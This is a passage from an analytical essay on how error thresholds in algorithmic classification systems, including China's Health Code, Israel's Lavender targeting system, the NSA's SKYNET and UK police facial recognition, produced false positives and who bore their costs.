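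States could also use foreign data to get around the problem. Yang warns in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies can improve the AI that dictatorships use for repression. According to *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, the Chinese Communist Party now uses large language models to automate censorship and suppress dissent in advance. If those models were trained on large amounts of uncensored foreign text, they may already have much of the information that Yang had to add from Twitter, so the experiment could overstate the problem for newer systems.

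### China's Health Code

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of threshold whiplash is the Health Code, which China used during the Covid-19 pandemic. It gave each person a green, yellow or red status based on their supposed risk of infection. The colour could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or even leave home. Being flagged red therefore immediately restricted a person's freedom, often without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

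Under the "zero-covid" policy, the state wanted to stop every outbreak, so it treated a missed infection as a very serious error. In the earlier cost formula, that means a high M and a low threshold. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the system's high sensitivity produced false positives. They cite a Chinese news report from March 2020 about phone-location errors that had put users in quarantine.

The best-known red codes were probably deliberate, not software errors. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, depositors tried to travel there to demand their money, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them. These depositors were false positives in that the code marked healthy people as a health risk. But a more accurate classifier wouldn't have helped them, because they were the people the officials wanted to stop. It also wouldn't have helped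 the civilians whom Colombian soldiers passed off as guerrillas.

In October 2022, banners attacking the surveillance state appeared on a bridge in Beijing. In November, people in several cities protested against pandemic restrictions by holding up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government announced the most sweeping easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. But it also became stricter about dissent, detaining or pressuring some of the protesters.

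#### Codes or lockdowns?

Anastasopoulos and Lian blame the protests on both the codes and the lockdowns, without testing which mattered more. A lockdown confines everyone in an area, healthy or infected, without classifying individuals, so in Kalyvas's terms it is closer to an indiscriminate measure. If the lockdowns caused the protests, the episode is weak evidence that a classifier's false positives can force a government to retreat.

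The timing suggests that lockdowns were the main cause of the protests. The code was already putting people in quarantine by mistake in March 2020, but the nationwide protests came more than two and a half years later. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves describe the protesters as angry about lockdown rules. People also mostly had to sort out a wrong red code alone, whereas everyone in a locked-down building had the same complaint at the same time. But grievances can build up for years before people act on them, and the Henan case gave the public a reason to distrust the codes. The codes probably contributed, but they seem unlikely to have brought people onto the streets without the lockdowns.

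The protests were only one reason for the reversal. The economy and the administration were under growing strain, and officials said that the latest variant of the virus was milder. The government loosened the restrictions themselves rather than adjusting the code to flag fewer people, so "threshold whiplash" is a slightly misleading name for what happened.

### When errors fall on a minority

In Xinjiang, the state flagged people on weak evidence for years without a retreat like the one in December 2022. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes repression in Xinjiang on a scale "previously unimaginable". The closest thing to a retreat came in December 2019, when the government presented the camps as a success by claiming that everyone in them had "graduated".

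In the week of June 2017 that the leaked bulletin covers, officials put nearly two thirds of the flagged people in camps. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect large numbers of alerts to overwhelm the security services, but a state that is willing to pay for enough camps doesn't have to work out which alerts are false. The number of alerts is a problem mainly for a government that wants to let innocent people go or can't afford to lock them up.

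The obvious explanation for the difference is that the pandemic restrictions affected people the government needed. Workers, shopkeepers and students across the country had the same grievance, and keeping them at home damaged the economy. The errors in Xinjiang mainly affected a Muslim minority, and most Chinese citizens had little reason to fear that the platform would flag them next. In 1930 Stalin similarly restrained his officials when they began to seize the property of middle peasants, whom he needed on the collective farms.

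There are other plausible explanations. The state controlled Xinjiang more tightly and had locked up many of the people who might have protested. It may also have valued the policies differently. Beijing could give up zero-covid without helping its political opponents, but it saw failing to catch a separatist in Xinjiang as a threat to its rule. In that case, M would have stayed high there even if the government had cared more about innocent Uyghurs. Two cases that differ in so many ways can't show which explanation is right.

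The dilemma therefore depends only partly on who the victims are. Anger over false positives seems to limit a government mainly when the angry people can act together and the government needs their cooperation. Real dissidents learn to avoid detection whoever is wrongly flagged, so the government still misses opponents. But a government that expects no backlash can respond by lowering the threshold further, which puts more innocent people at risk.

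Even belonging to a group the government needs may not protect someone whom the system flags individually. The people quarantined because of phone-location errors in early 2020 were ordinary users of a nationwide system, as were the Henan depositors two years later. Neither group's complaints led Beijing to abandon the health codes, which it did only after protests had spread to several cities and the whole zero-COVID policy had become expensive to maintain.

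## Reports on algorithmic targeting in war

China has used police platforms and its Health Code to put people in camps or quarantine. Israel and the United States have used software to help decide whom and what to bomb. The evidence about the Israeli and American systems is much thinner, and comes mainly from leaked slides, anonymous officers and official denials. Dell and Querubin could measure the effect of bombing in Vietnam because the data tapes had survived, but nobody outside the Israeli army has had equivalent records from Gaza.

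### How Lavender chose its names

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) was the first public account of the Israeli system and is still the fullest. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The war began after Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. All six said they had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

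They said Lavender's scores measured how closely people resembled known members of the military wings of Hamas and the smaller group Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, had published a book under a pen name that proposed such a machine to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. His examples of suspicious features included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Once the bombing began, many Gazans had innocent reasons to change phones and move often.

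The officers said Lavender also flagged police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people whose phone had once belonged to a militant. Some of these errors probably came from the training data. One source complained that the engineers had included civil defence workers among their examples of Hamas operatives. A classifier trained on those examples will flag more civil defence workers, and a check against the same labels would count them as correct.

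In the first weeks of the war, the list grew to as many as 37,000 names.

### What 90% accuracy meant

At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, Abraham's sources said, analysts checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people by hand and found that about 90% were linked to the armed groups. The army then let officers adopt the list wholesale. Ynet, an Israeli news site, also describes the random sample and the approval that followed.

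Because the analysts sampled people whom Lavender had already flagged, the remaining 10% is the share of flags that were wrong. If that share held across all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The false positive rate would be much lower, at about 0.16% of the 2.3 million people in Gaza.

The figure of 3,700 is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people and 30 were listed by mistake, the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people. A bigger problem is that an average doesn't show how much higher the error rate may be among the names added by lowering the threshold, which have weaker evidence behind them. For example, the overall share would be about 10% if 5% of the first 30,000 names and 31% of the last 7,000 were wrong.

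The analysts also had to decide who really was a militant, presumably using the army's own intelligence. If their files drew on the same phone records as Lavender, the two would agree even when both were wrong. A sample of flagged people can't show how many militants the system missed, and none of the published accounts gives that number.

### Twenty seconds per name

Officers did not have to find out why Lavender had flagged someone or look at the raw intelligence. One told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure the person was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so this check could catch the obvious mistake of flagging a woman, but it could not catch an innocent man.

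At 20 seconds per name, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The Leningrad troika of 1937 had about two minutes for each case. In the Guardian's account, which Ednews reposted, one officer said he had "zero added-value as a human" beyond stamping his approval.

The army had told its officers that they could defer to the machine, which people under time pressure often do anyway. One of Abraham's sources said that mistakes "were treated statistically", meaning that an officer who wasn't sure about a particular name could rely on the machine's overall accuracy. If the officers are right, the Israeli army worked out an error rate and accepted it, which Stalin's police and the Phoenix Program apparently never did.

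### Pressure for more targets

Two days into the war in Gaza, the Israeli army's chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When told that the army didn't have that many approved targets, he said he didn't care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, takes this exchange from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, including buildings, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

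One officer told Abraham that on days without enough high-scoring targets, they attacked at a lower threshold, while superiors shouted at them to bring more. An evaluator with a fixed number of places to fill also lowers the threshold when high scores are scarce. When the army broadened its definition of a Hamas operative, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence staff, and the officer thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them. In the cost formula, this objection concerns k, the cost of acting, rather than F, the harm to the innocent.

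By April 2024 the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk, for several reasons according to Abraham's sources. One said the strikes on junior militants lasted only a week or two and ended mainly because the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The dates don't fit neatly, since the army reportedly approved the list only after two weeks. Other sources mentioned American pressure. By then Israel had also destroyed or damaged most homes and displaced almost everybody, so the army's records of who lived where were not much use. The army's wish to save bombs and American pressure apparently did more to protect wrongly flagged Gazans than anything they could do themselves.

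### The separate allowance for bystanders

Most strikes on junior suspects hit their homes, usually at night, because the army could find them most easily there. A program called Where's Daddy? tracked flagged men and alerted officers when the men came home to their families. Abraham's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. They said that before the war it had not accepted any civilian deaths in strikes on junior operatives.

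These bystanders were not false positives, because nobody had flagged them. Counting them as false positives makes the classifier look more important than it was. Suppose an army strikes the homes of 1,000 flagged men, 100 of whom are innocent, and each strike also kills two bystanders. The strikes kill 2,100 innocent people. A perfect classifier would have saved 300 of them, the 100 wrongly flagged men and the 200 bystanders who died with them. The other 1,800 were bystanders killed alongside correctly flagged men.

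An officer who accepts 15 bystander deaths to kill someone 90% likely to be a junior operative is treating a missed operative as at least 17 times as bad as the death of an innocent person. Under the earlier rule, which allowed no bystander deaths, the ratio was at most about 1.2. One officer said that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. After that day the army probably became both more afraid of missing a militant and less concerned about civilians, but the rule doesn't show how much each contributed to the change.

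The allowance applied to estimated deaths, and the estimates were crude. Abraham's sources said that a program took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. A house with ten residents counted as five people if half the neighbourhood had gone. The count left out families who had moved in with relatives. Human Rights Watch (2024) looked at four of the army's digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

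Other reporting supports the claim that the limits rose. The New York Times reported in December 2024, after reviewing military records and interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order issued on 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier wars the limit had usually been zero, sometimes five and only rarely ten or more. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* adds that officers relaxed the criteria for whom they could kill at home while raising the number of civilian deaths they would accept. The magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, which draws on accounts from 15 intelligence officers, reports that the authorised number reached three digits for senior commanders hiding in tunnels. The officers also said that Israel kept American officials informed of the expected deaths, so the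 United States, whose pressure may have helped to end the bulk strikes, knew at least some of the figures.

### What the army denies and what outsiders can check

The army rejects much of this. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom officers could attack. According to UPI (2024), the army also says its analysts must examine each target independently, and its spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended the database. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison of the two accounts on the legal blog Opinio Juris, points out that the army doesn't seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

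A public lecture in February 2023 makes the denial about prediction hard to accept. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre described to an audience at Tel Aviv University a system that looks for dangerous people by their similarity to known operatives. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The lecture doesn't show how carefully people checked the names after 7 October.

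| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Software ranked people by resemblance to known militants | A Unit 8200 officer's lecture, as well as anonymous officers |
| 15,000 targets attacked in 35 days | The army |
| Looser limits on bystander deaths | The army told the New York Times that its rules had changed; the limits themselves come from records the newspaper saw and from anonymous officers |
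| 37,000 names, 90% accuracy, 20-second checks, a lower threshold on slow days | Anonymous officers only |

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It also acknowledges that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

#### Later testimony and counts of the dead

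More testimony came out in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's acronym for expected civilian deaths. Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One man in the film calls 20 deaths a "benchmark" and recalls approval for 500 deaths in a strike on a single target, according to The National (2026). Another says he helped develop Lavender and was uncomfortable about it.

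The film adds detail but is not independent confirmation, because Abraham worked on both it and the 2024 article, and the directors say they had already published some of the testimony in earlier reports. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, questions whether the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. O'Donoghue (2026), in *The Real “NAZA”*, written for a group that campaigns against what it sees as anti-Israel bias in the media, accuses the directors of misleading editing. The soldiers understandably hid their identities because they feared retaliation, but their anonymity makes these objections difficult to settle.

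A count of the dead could in principle provide evidence that doesn't depend on witnesses. AURDIP's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reprints a 2025 investigation of a military intelligence database. In May 2025 the database listed about 8,900 named militants as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had recorded about 53,000 deaths. The 83% estimate is too high if the database omits many dead fighters. It also covers every kind of attack and counts misidentified men and bystanders together, so nobody can work out Lavender's error rate from it.

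The army seems to have been unsure whom it had killed. In November 2023 a senior official implied that it had killed over 10,000 militants, but an official assessment a month later put the number at 7,860. In February 2024 the army's count fell from 13,000 to 12,000 within a week. An army that can't count the militants it has killed is unlikely to know how many other people it killed because it mistook them for militants.

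Official investigations haven't filled the gap. *Israeli military to open criminal probes into 2 Gaza attacks* (Muller, 2026) reported that the Israeli military announced two criminal investigations in August 2026, after reviewing 150 incidents. One concerns the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old girl, and the other the killing of 15 emergency workers. Neither is about how the army put people on a target list.

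### SKYNET and the phones of 55 million people

Official error rates exist for SKYNET, an American system. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, described it in 2012 slides that the Intercept later published. SKYNET scored people in Pakistan by their phone and travel records to find al-Qaeda couriers.

The slides give false positive rates of 0.18% and 0.008% for different versions of the software. Both go with a threshold at which SKYNET would miss half of the couriers. The NSA had phone records for about 55 million people. Nobody has published the number of couriers among them, but if there were 1,000, the results would look like this:

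| False positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Couriers flagged | Share of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 500 | 99.5% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 500 | 90% |

Lavender's implied false positive rate of 0.16% is almost the same as the higher of these, but only about 10% of its flags would be wrong because the base rate is much higher. If Lavender's list was mostly right, more than one in 100 Gazans belonged to an armed group, whereas the table assumes one courier in every 55,000 people.

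The real rates may also have been worse than the slides suggest. Patrick Ball, a statistician who has given evidence in war crimes trials, told the technology site Ars Technica that the NSA's results were "ridiculously optimistic". The NSA had only seven known couriers. It trained the software on six of them and on ordinary phone users, then tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen people. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes Ball's complaint that the NSA hadn't kept its test records out of the training. Software can do well on people it has already seen labelled as innocent and still raise many false alarms about strangers. The numbers are also tiny, since 0.008% of 100,000 is eight people.

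In one publicly known error, SKYNET flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas to report (Nextgov, *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?*, 2016). A journalist who meets militants can have the same travel pattern as one of their couriers.

It is much less clear that anyone died because of a SKYNET score. Ars Technica's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016) puts the number of people killed by American drones in Pakistan at between 2,500 and 4,000. That is fewer than the 4,400 innocent people whom even the better version would have flagged, so the United States can't have bombed everyone on such a list. The slides call the results preliminary. A courier may also be more useful alive, because following him can lead to his commanders. Just Security's *How Should International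 Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins, writing in the Guardian, challenged the press accounts.

A former head of both the NSA and the CIA said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of who called whom, when and from where. Phone records clearly contributed to some strikes. But no published evidence connects a particular death to SKYNET, and the figure of thousands of deaths goes well beyond what the slides can support.

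### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reports that the strike killed about 120 children. It also reports that Maven, a targeting system from the American software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

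Press reports that cite American officials attribute the deadly Iran school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The Pentagon's findings could help to settle this, but Newsweek wrote that they were still secret on 26 November. The Pentagon began its investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The investigation was in its final stages by 19 June (KABC, *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike*, 2026), and members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

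If the press accounts are right, the error in Minab differed from Lavender's. The military would have had an outdated record that wrongly listed a school as a military site, rather than a doubtful score for a person, and raising a threshold doesn't correct a record. Armies made such mistakes long before AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied on outdated maps. Software could still have contributed to the deaths in Minab by allowing so many strikes in one day that nobody had time to look at recent images, but the public evidence isn't good enough to say whether it did.

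### Does better accuracy mean fewer innocent deaths?

Defenders of these systems can fairly point out that human analysts also pick the wrong people, especially when they are tired or angry. One Lavender user said he trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier. An army can test software on a sample and adjust its threshold, which is hard to do with an analyst's hunch. Missing a militant can also get people killed, as Israelis had learned on 7 October. Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, argues that a system like Lavender was inevitable in that war. Zlochin defends the casualty estimates as a safeguard, and an army indeed can't limit civilian deaths without first trying to predict them.

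If analysts choosing the same 37,000 names would have been wrong 20% of the time, Lavender, with a 10% error rate, would have kept about 3,700 innocent people off the list. The analysts' error rate may have been that high, since nobody has published one for the same cases. But analysts could not have produced 37,000 names in a few weeks. If they had produced 5,000 with a 20% error rate, the list would have included 1,000 innocent people, compared with Lavender's 3,700. The defence holds if the number of targets stays fixed, but the software's main attraction in Gaza was that it could produce more targets.

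Better weapons may also increase demand for targets. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that precision weapons and drones require whole organisations to find targets. Ben Daniel claims that as Israeli bombs became more accurate, the number of unintended victims grew, because precision became an argument for using force more often.

Suchman's more basic objection, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, is that claims about precise warfare confuse whether a weapon hits the point it was aimed at with whether the person there is a legitimate target. A missile that lands within a metre of the wrong man is accurate only in the first sense. Suchman argues that better aim cannot make up for uncertainty about who is a legitimate target, which is greatest when fighters wear no uniform and armies identify them by behaviour and associations. Under the laws of war, attackers must treat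 a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

One of Suchman's examples is a 2010 strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in which American forces killed 23 unarmed people. Drone crews, analysts and ground troops had all helped to misidentify the group as a threat, despite having live video. The strike supports Suchman's distinction, but also the defenders' point that people make terrible mistakes without a classifier.

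The objection applies less directly to Lavender's 90%, which was a claim about who people were, not where bombs landed. An army that checked a sample of names against good independent evidence would learn something about identification. But the check would measure only agreement with the army's definition of a militant, not who is in the house when the bomb lands. Abraham and Szor report that in many cases the target was not there. Suppose 90% of the names are right, 80% of the men are still at home when the strike comes, and 95% of the bombs hit the right house. If those chances are independent, only 68% of the strikes hit a militant.

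Suchman also cites a study by Jon Lindsay, who served with an American special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province. Lindsay found that the unit's targeting process reinforced its existing preference for raids and its mandate to produce targets, and detracted from its understanding of the people around it. Fitzgerald (2025) likewise argues in *Death by Data* that analysing people as data creates a bias towards action. If so, an army will tend to respond to any improvement in accuracy by carrying out more strikes, unless someone also limits the number of strikes.

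## Tests and records of police facial recognition

The fullest public record of officials choosing a threshold comes from the British police. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software they used to identify suspects from photographs made more mistakes with some groups than with others. They raised the threshold to reduce the problem but reversed the change the next month. Unlike the people on Lavender's list, those at risk could vote, sue and talk to newspapers, so the case is a good test of whether political voice limits error.

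### Searching 19 million custody photographs

The 2024 decision concerned retrospective facial recognition. Live facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera, while a retrospective search starts with a picture of a past event, such as a frame from a security camera or a doorbell video. Officers submit the picture to the Police National Database, where Cognitec software compares it with about 19 million police photographs of people in custody. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software that the Home Office, the interior ministry, published that December.

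The software scores how closely each custody photograph resembles the submitted picture and returns the highest-scoring ones that reach the threshold. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

The risk of a false positive falls on people in the database who look like the person in the picture. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the photographs include large numbers of people who were never charged with a crime.

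### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full test results. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used clear photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and teenage police cadets) to search about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches, the database also held a photograph of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In another 3,914 it did not, so any face the software returned was somebody else's.

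The laboratory's false positive rate is the share of this second set of searches that returned at least one wrong face. In earlier sections, the false positive rate is a share of innocent people rather than of searches.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong face returned, all groups | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
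| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removes more than 90% of the false positives and loses fewer than one in 100 true matches. Raising it to 0.90 removes the remaining false positives but loses about seven more true matches in every 100.

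Newspapers reported that the software produced false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. That ratio comes from the 0.80 row and is imprecise. White women probably accounted for about 800 of the searches, so their 0.1% rate represents roughly one false positive, and a second would have halved the ratio. The gap itself is clear, because about one in ten searches for Black women produced a false positive.

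The ratio is also a poor measure of harm. At a threshold of 0.70 it falls to about five, but only because the software makes many more mistakes with white women too. The laboratory notes that a higher threshold widens the relative gap between groups while reducing false positives in all of them.

The laboratory also estimated which groups the top wrong candidates would come from if the police searched for the same mix of people as they arrest. Black women make up about 1% of those arrested but would be 9% of the wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men make up 69% of those arrested and would be 29% of the wrong candidates. These figures would differ on the real database, since the test database held as many Black women as white men. The laboratory concluded more generally that the choice of whom to search for can affect the balance between groups more than the software's bias does.

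None of these rates applies directly to police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly good, so the software would find fewer of the right people in blurred security footage. The real database is also about 100 times as large, and each extra photograph adds a chance of matching a lookalike. If every photograph carried the same independent chance of a wrong match, a false positive rate of 0.2% on the test database would become about 19% on the real one, and a rate of 2.7% would become 94%. The true increase is probably smaller, because some faces attract many of the wrong matches and officers may narrow a search by age or sex. But a threshold that produces few wrong matches in a test could still produce many in police use.

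### A higher threshold for one month

Two journalists, Wilding and Boffey, obtained internal documents about what the police did with these findings. Their article based on the documents, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reports that an early review by the laboratory reached police chiefs in September 2024. The review found that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. In 2022, the Home Office's own tests had already found more false positives among women than men, and differences between racial groups.

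The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

The council's documents say that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Unlike most of the agencies in earlier sections, the British police wrote down the harm they were accepting.

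The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police now use. The Home Office says the police setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. The laboratory's results suggest that this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

#### What the lost leads were worth

At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have cut the number of searches with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. How much the police lost depends on how many of the other 10,500 searches had included the right person, and that number has not been published.

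If the higher threshold kept 90% of the true matches, roughly what the laboratory found at 0.90, and returned nobody else, only about 16% of searches would have had a true match to find. Over 70% of the old results would then have contained only the wrong people, and the forces would have been complaining mainly about losing those results.

Poor pictures could make the loss much more serious. A blurred image of the right person gets a lower score, and the National Physical Laboratory warns that the threshold may need adjusting for image quality. If the higher threshold kept only a third of the true matches, then 42% of searches had a true match to find, and only a quarter of the results at the old threshold were worthless. The police would then have lost two thirds of the suspects the software could have identified. They could find out which account is closer to the truth by running searches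 at both thresholds for cases they had solved by other means.

The complaints could come only from the police. Officers notice immediately when a search returns nothing, but a person on a candidate list doesn't know about it unless an officer calls, and may not know why even then. In terms of the cost formula, the forces experienced M, the loss from missing a target, but saw very little of the harm that should have counted towards F.

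There is still a reasonable argument for a low threshold at this stage, because a flag need only lead to a person comparing two photographs. This takes little time and harms nobody if the person rejects the false matches. The strength of the argument depends on how well the checks after the flag work.

#### Who knew

Outsiders could not object to the reversal because they didn't know about it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing".

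In 2025, after the reversal, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and not to close any investigation before running the available images, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Forces had already run more than 250,000 searches in 2024.

After the findings became public, the government said in December 2025 that it had asked the inspectorate to examine how forces used the software. In November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog. People with a political voice seem to have had some effect, but only after they found out what had happened.

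### How well people check the matches

Facial recognition has helped the police catch offenders. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) describes Craig Walters, who attacked a woman after following her off a bus. South Wales Police ran facial recognition on security footage, including footage from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. He received a life sentence in 2021. A study by the same force found that an identification typically took minutes with the software and around 14 days without it. Fast identification can also protect innocent suspects if it leads the police to the offender before they settle on someone else.

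The police also argue that no one acts on a software match alone. The Home Office says that search results are intelligence, not evidence, and that two people must look at a match before investigators rely on it. According to the council's documents, by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database.

The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025), which represents the elected officials who oversee most police forces in England and Wales, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

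The inspectorate's findings, published in November 2026, give some reason to agree with them. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports that the inspectors found cases of "excessive reliance on potential matches" without enough checking. Some forces had not recorded their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. The inspectors also found that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

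Those findings weaken the claim that there have been no wrongful arrests, because a force that doesn't record that a search produced a suspect can't connect a later mistake to the search. They don't show how often officers relied too heavily on a match or that anyone was wrongly arrested.

The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the chiefs first raised the threshold. These percentages may not be comparable, because the inspectors may have included searches of local databases, or forces may have begun to submit better pictures. But there is no sign in the 74% figure that the police returned to anything like the stricter setting, at which only 14% of searches returned a match.

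Reviewing a match is also difficult. When the right person isn't in the database, the software picks out the most similar strangers from 19 million photographs, so an innocent candidate will look unusually like the suspect. A second officer's agreement that the faces match adds much less evidence than a phone record or an alibi would, because that officer has looked at the same two pictures.

#### Live cameras

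British police have been more cautious with live facial recognition. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre in Cambridge, notes that tests of the Metropolitan Police's live system found no statistically significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above. Scores from different software aren't comparable, so 0.6 there may be stricter than 0.8 on the national database. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems.

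One plausible reason for the difference is that live mistakes happen in public. A person wrongly stopped in the street knows at once that something has gone wrong. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, said police held him for 30 minutes after a false match, and he took the Metropolitan Police to court. Someone whose custody photograph comes up in a search has no similar occasion to complain. The Essex case is not enough to prove this explanation, though, since a force may pause a system only because a test went badly.

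### The replacement software

Part of the problem was old software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group for which its software performed worst, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in a version submitted for testing in 2024. The British police had last upgraded their software in 2021. Newer software can reduce false positives without losing as many true matches, so an upgrade could have made the police's choice less harsh.

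The Home Office has bought replacement software from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests says the new software can find people accurately at settings with no significant differences between groups. The ministry planned to try it in police work in early 2026. The inspectors still reported bias in November, which suggests the old software remained in use for at least part of the period they examined.

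The replacement software still needs a threshold. At 0.85, the old software's false positives also showed no statistically significant differences between groups, and it still found 97% of the people it should have found, so the police already had a fairer setting available, at least for clear photographs. The Home Office says the police can consider changing the new service's settings as a matter of operational policy, so forces that want more leads could ask for a lower threshold again.

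Large ratios between groups' false positive rates will persist even as software improves. CaraComp cites research on the best system available in March 2025, in which false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among eastern European men between 35 and 50. When the error rate in one group is almost zero, even a low rate in another can produce an enormous ratio. For a person in the database, the more useful number is how often a search will return their photograph by mistake.

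Deleting photographs that a force has kept for too long would also reduce false matches, whatever the threshold. Each one exposes another person to false matches, and removing people who shouldn't be in the database doesn't stop the police from finding suspects they may lawfully look for.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

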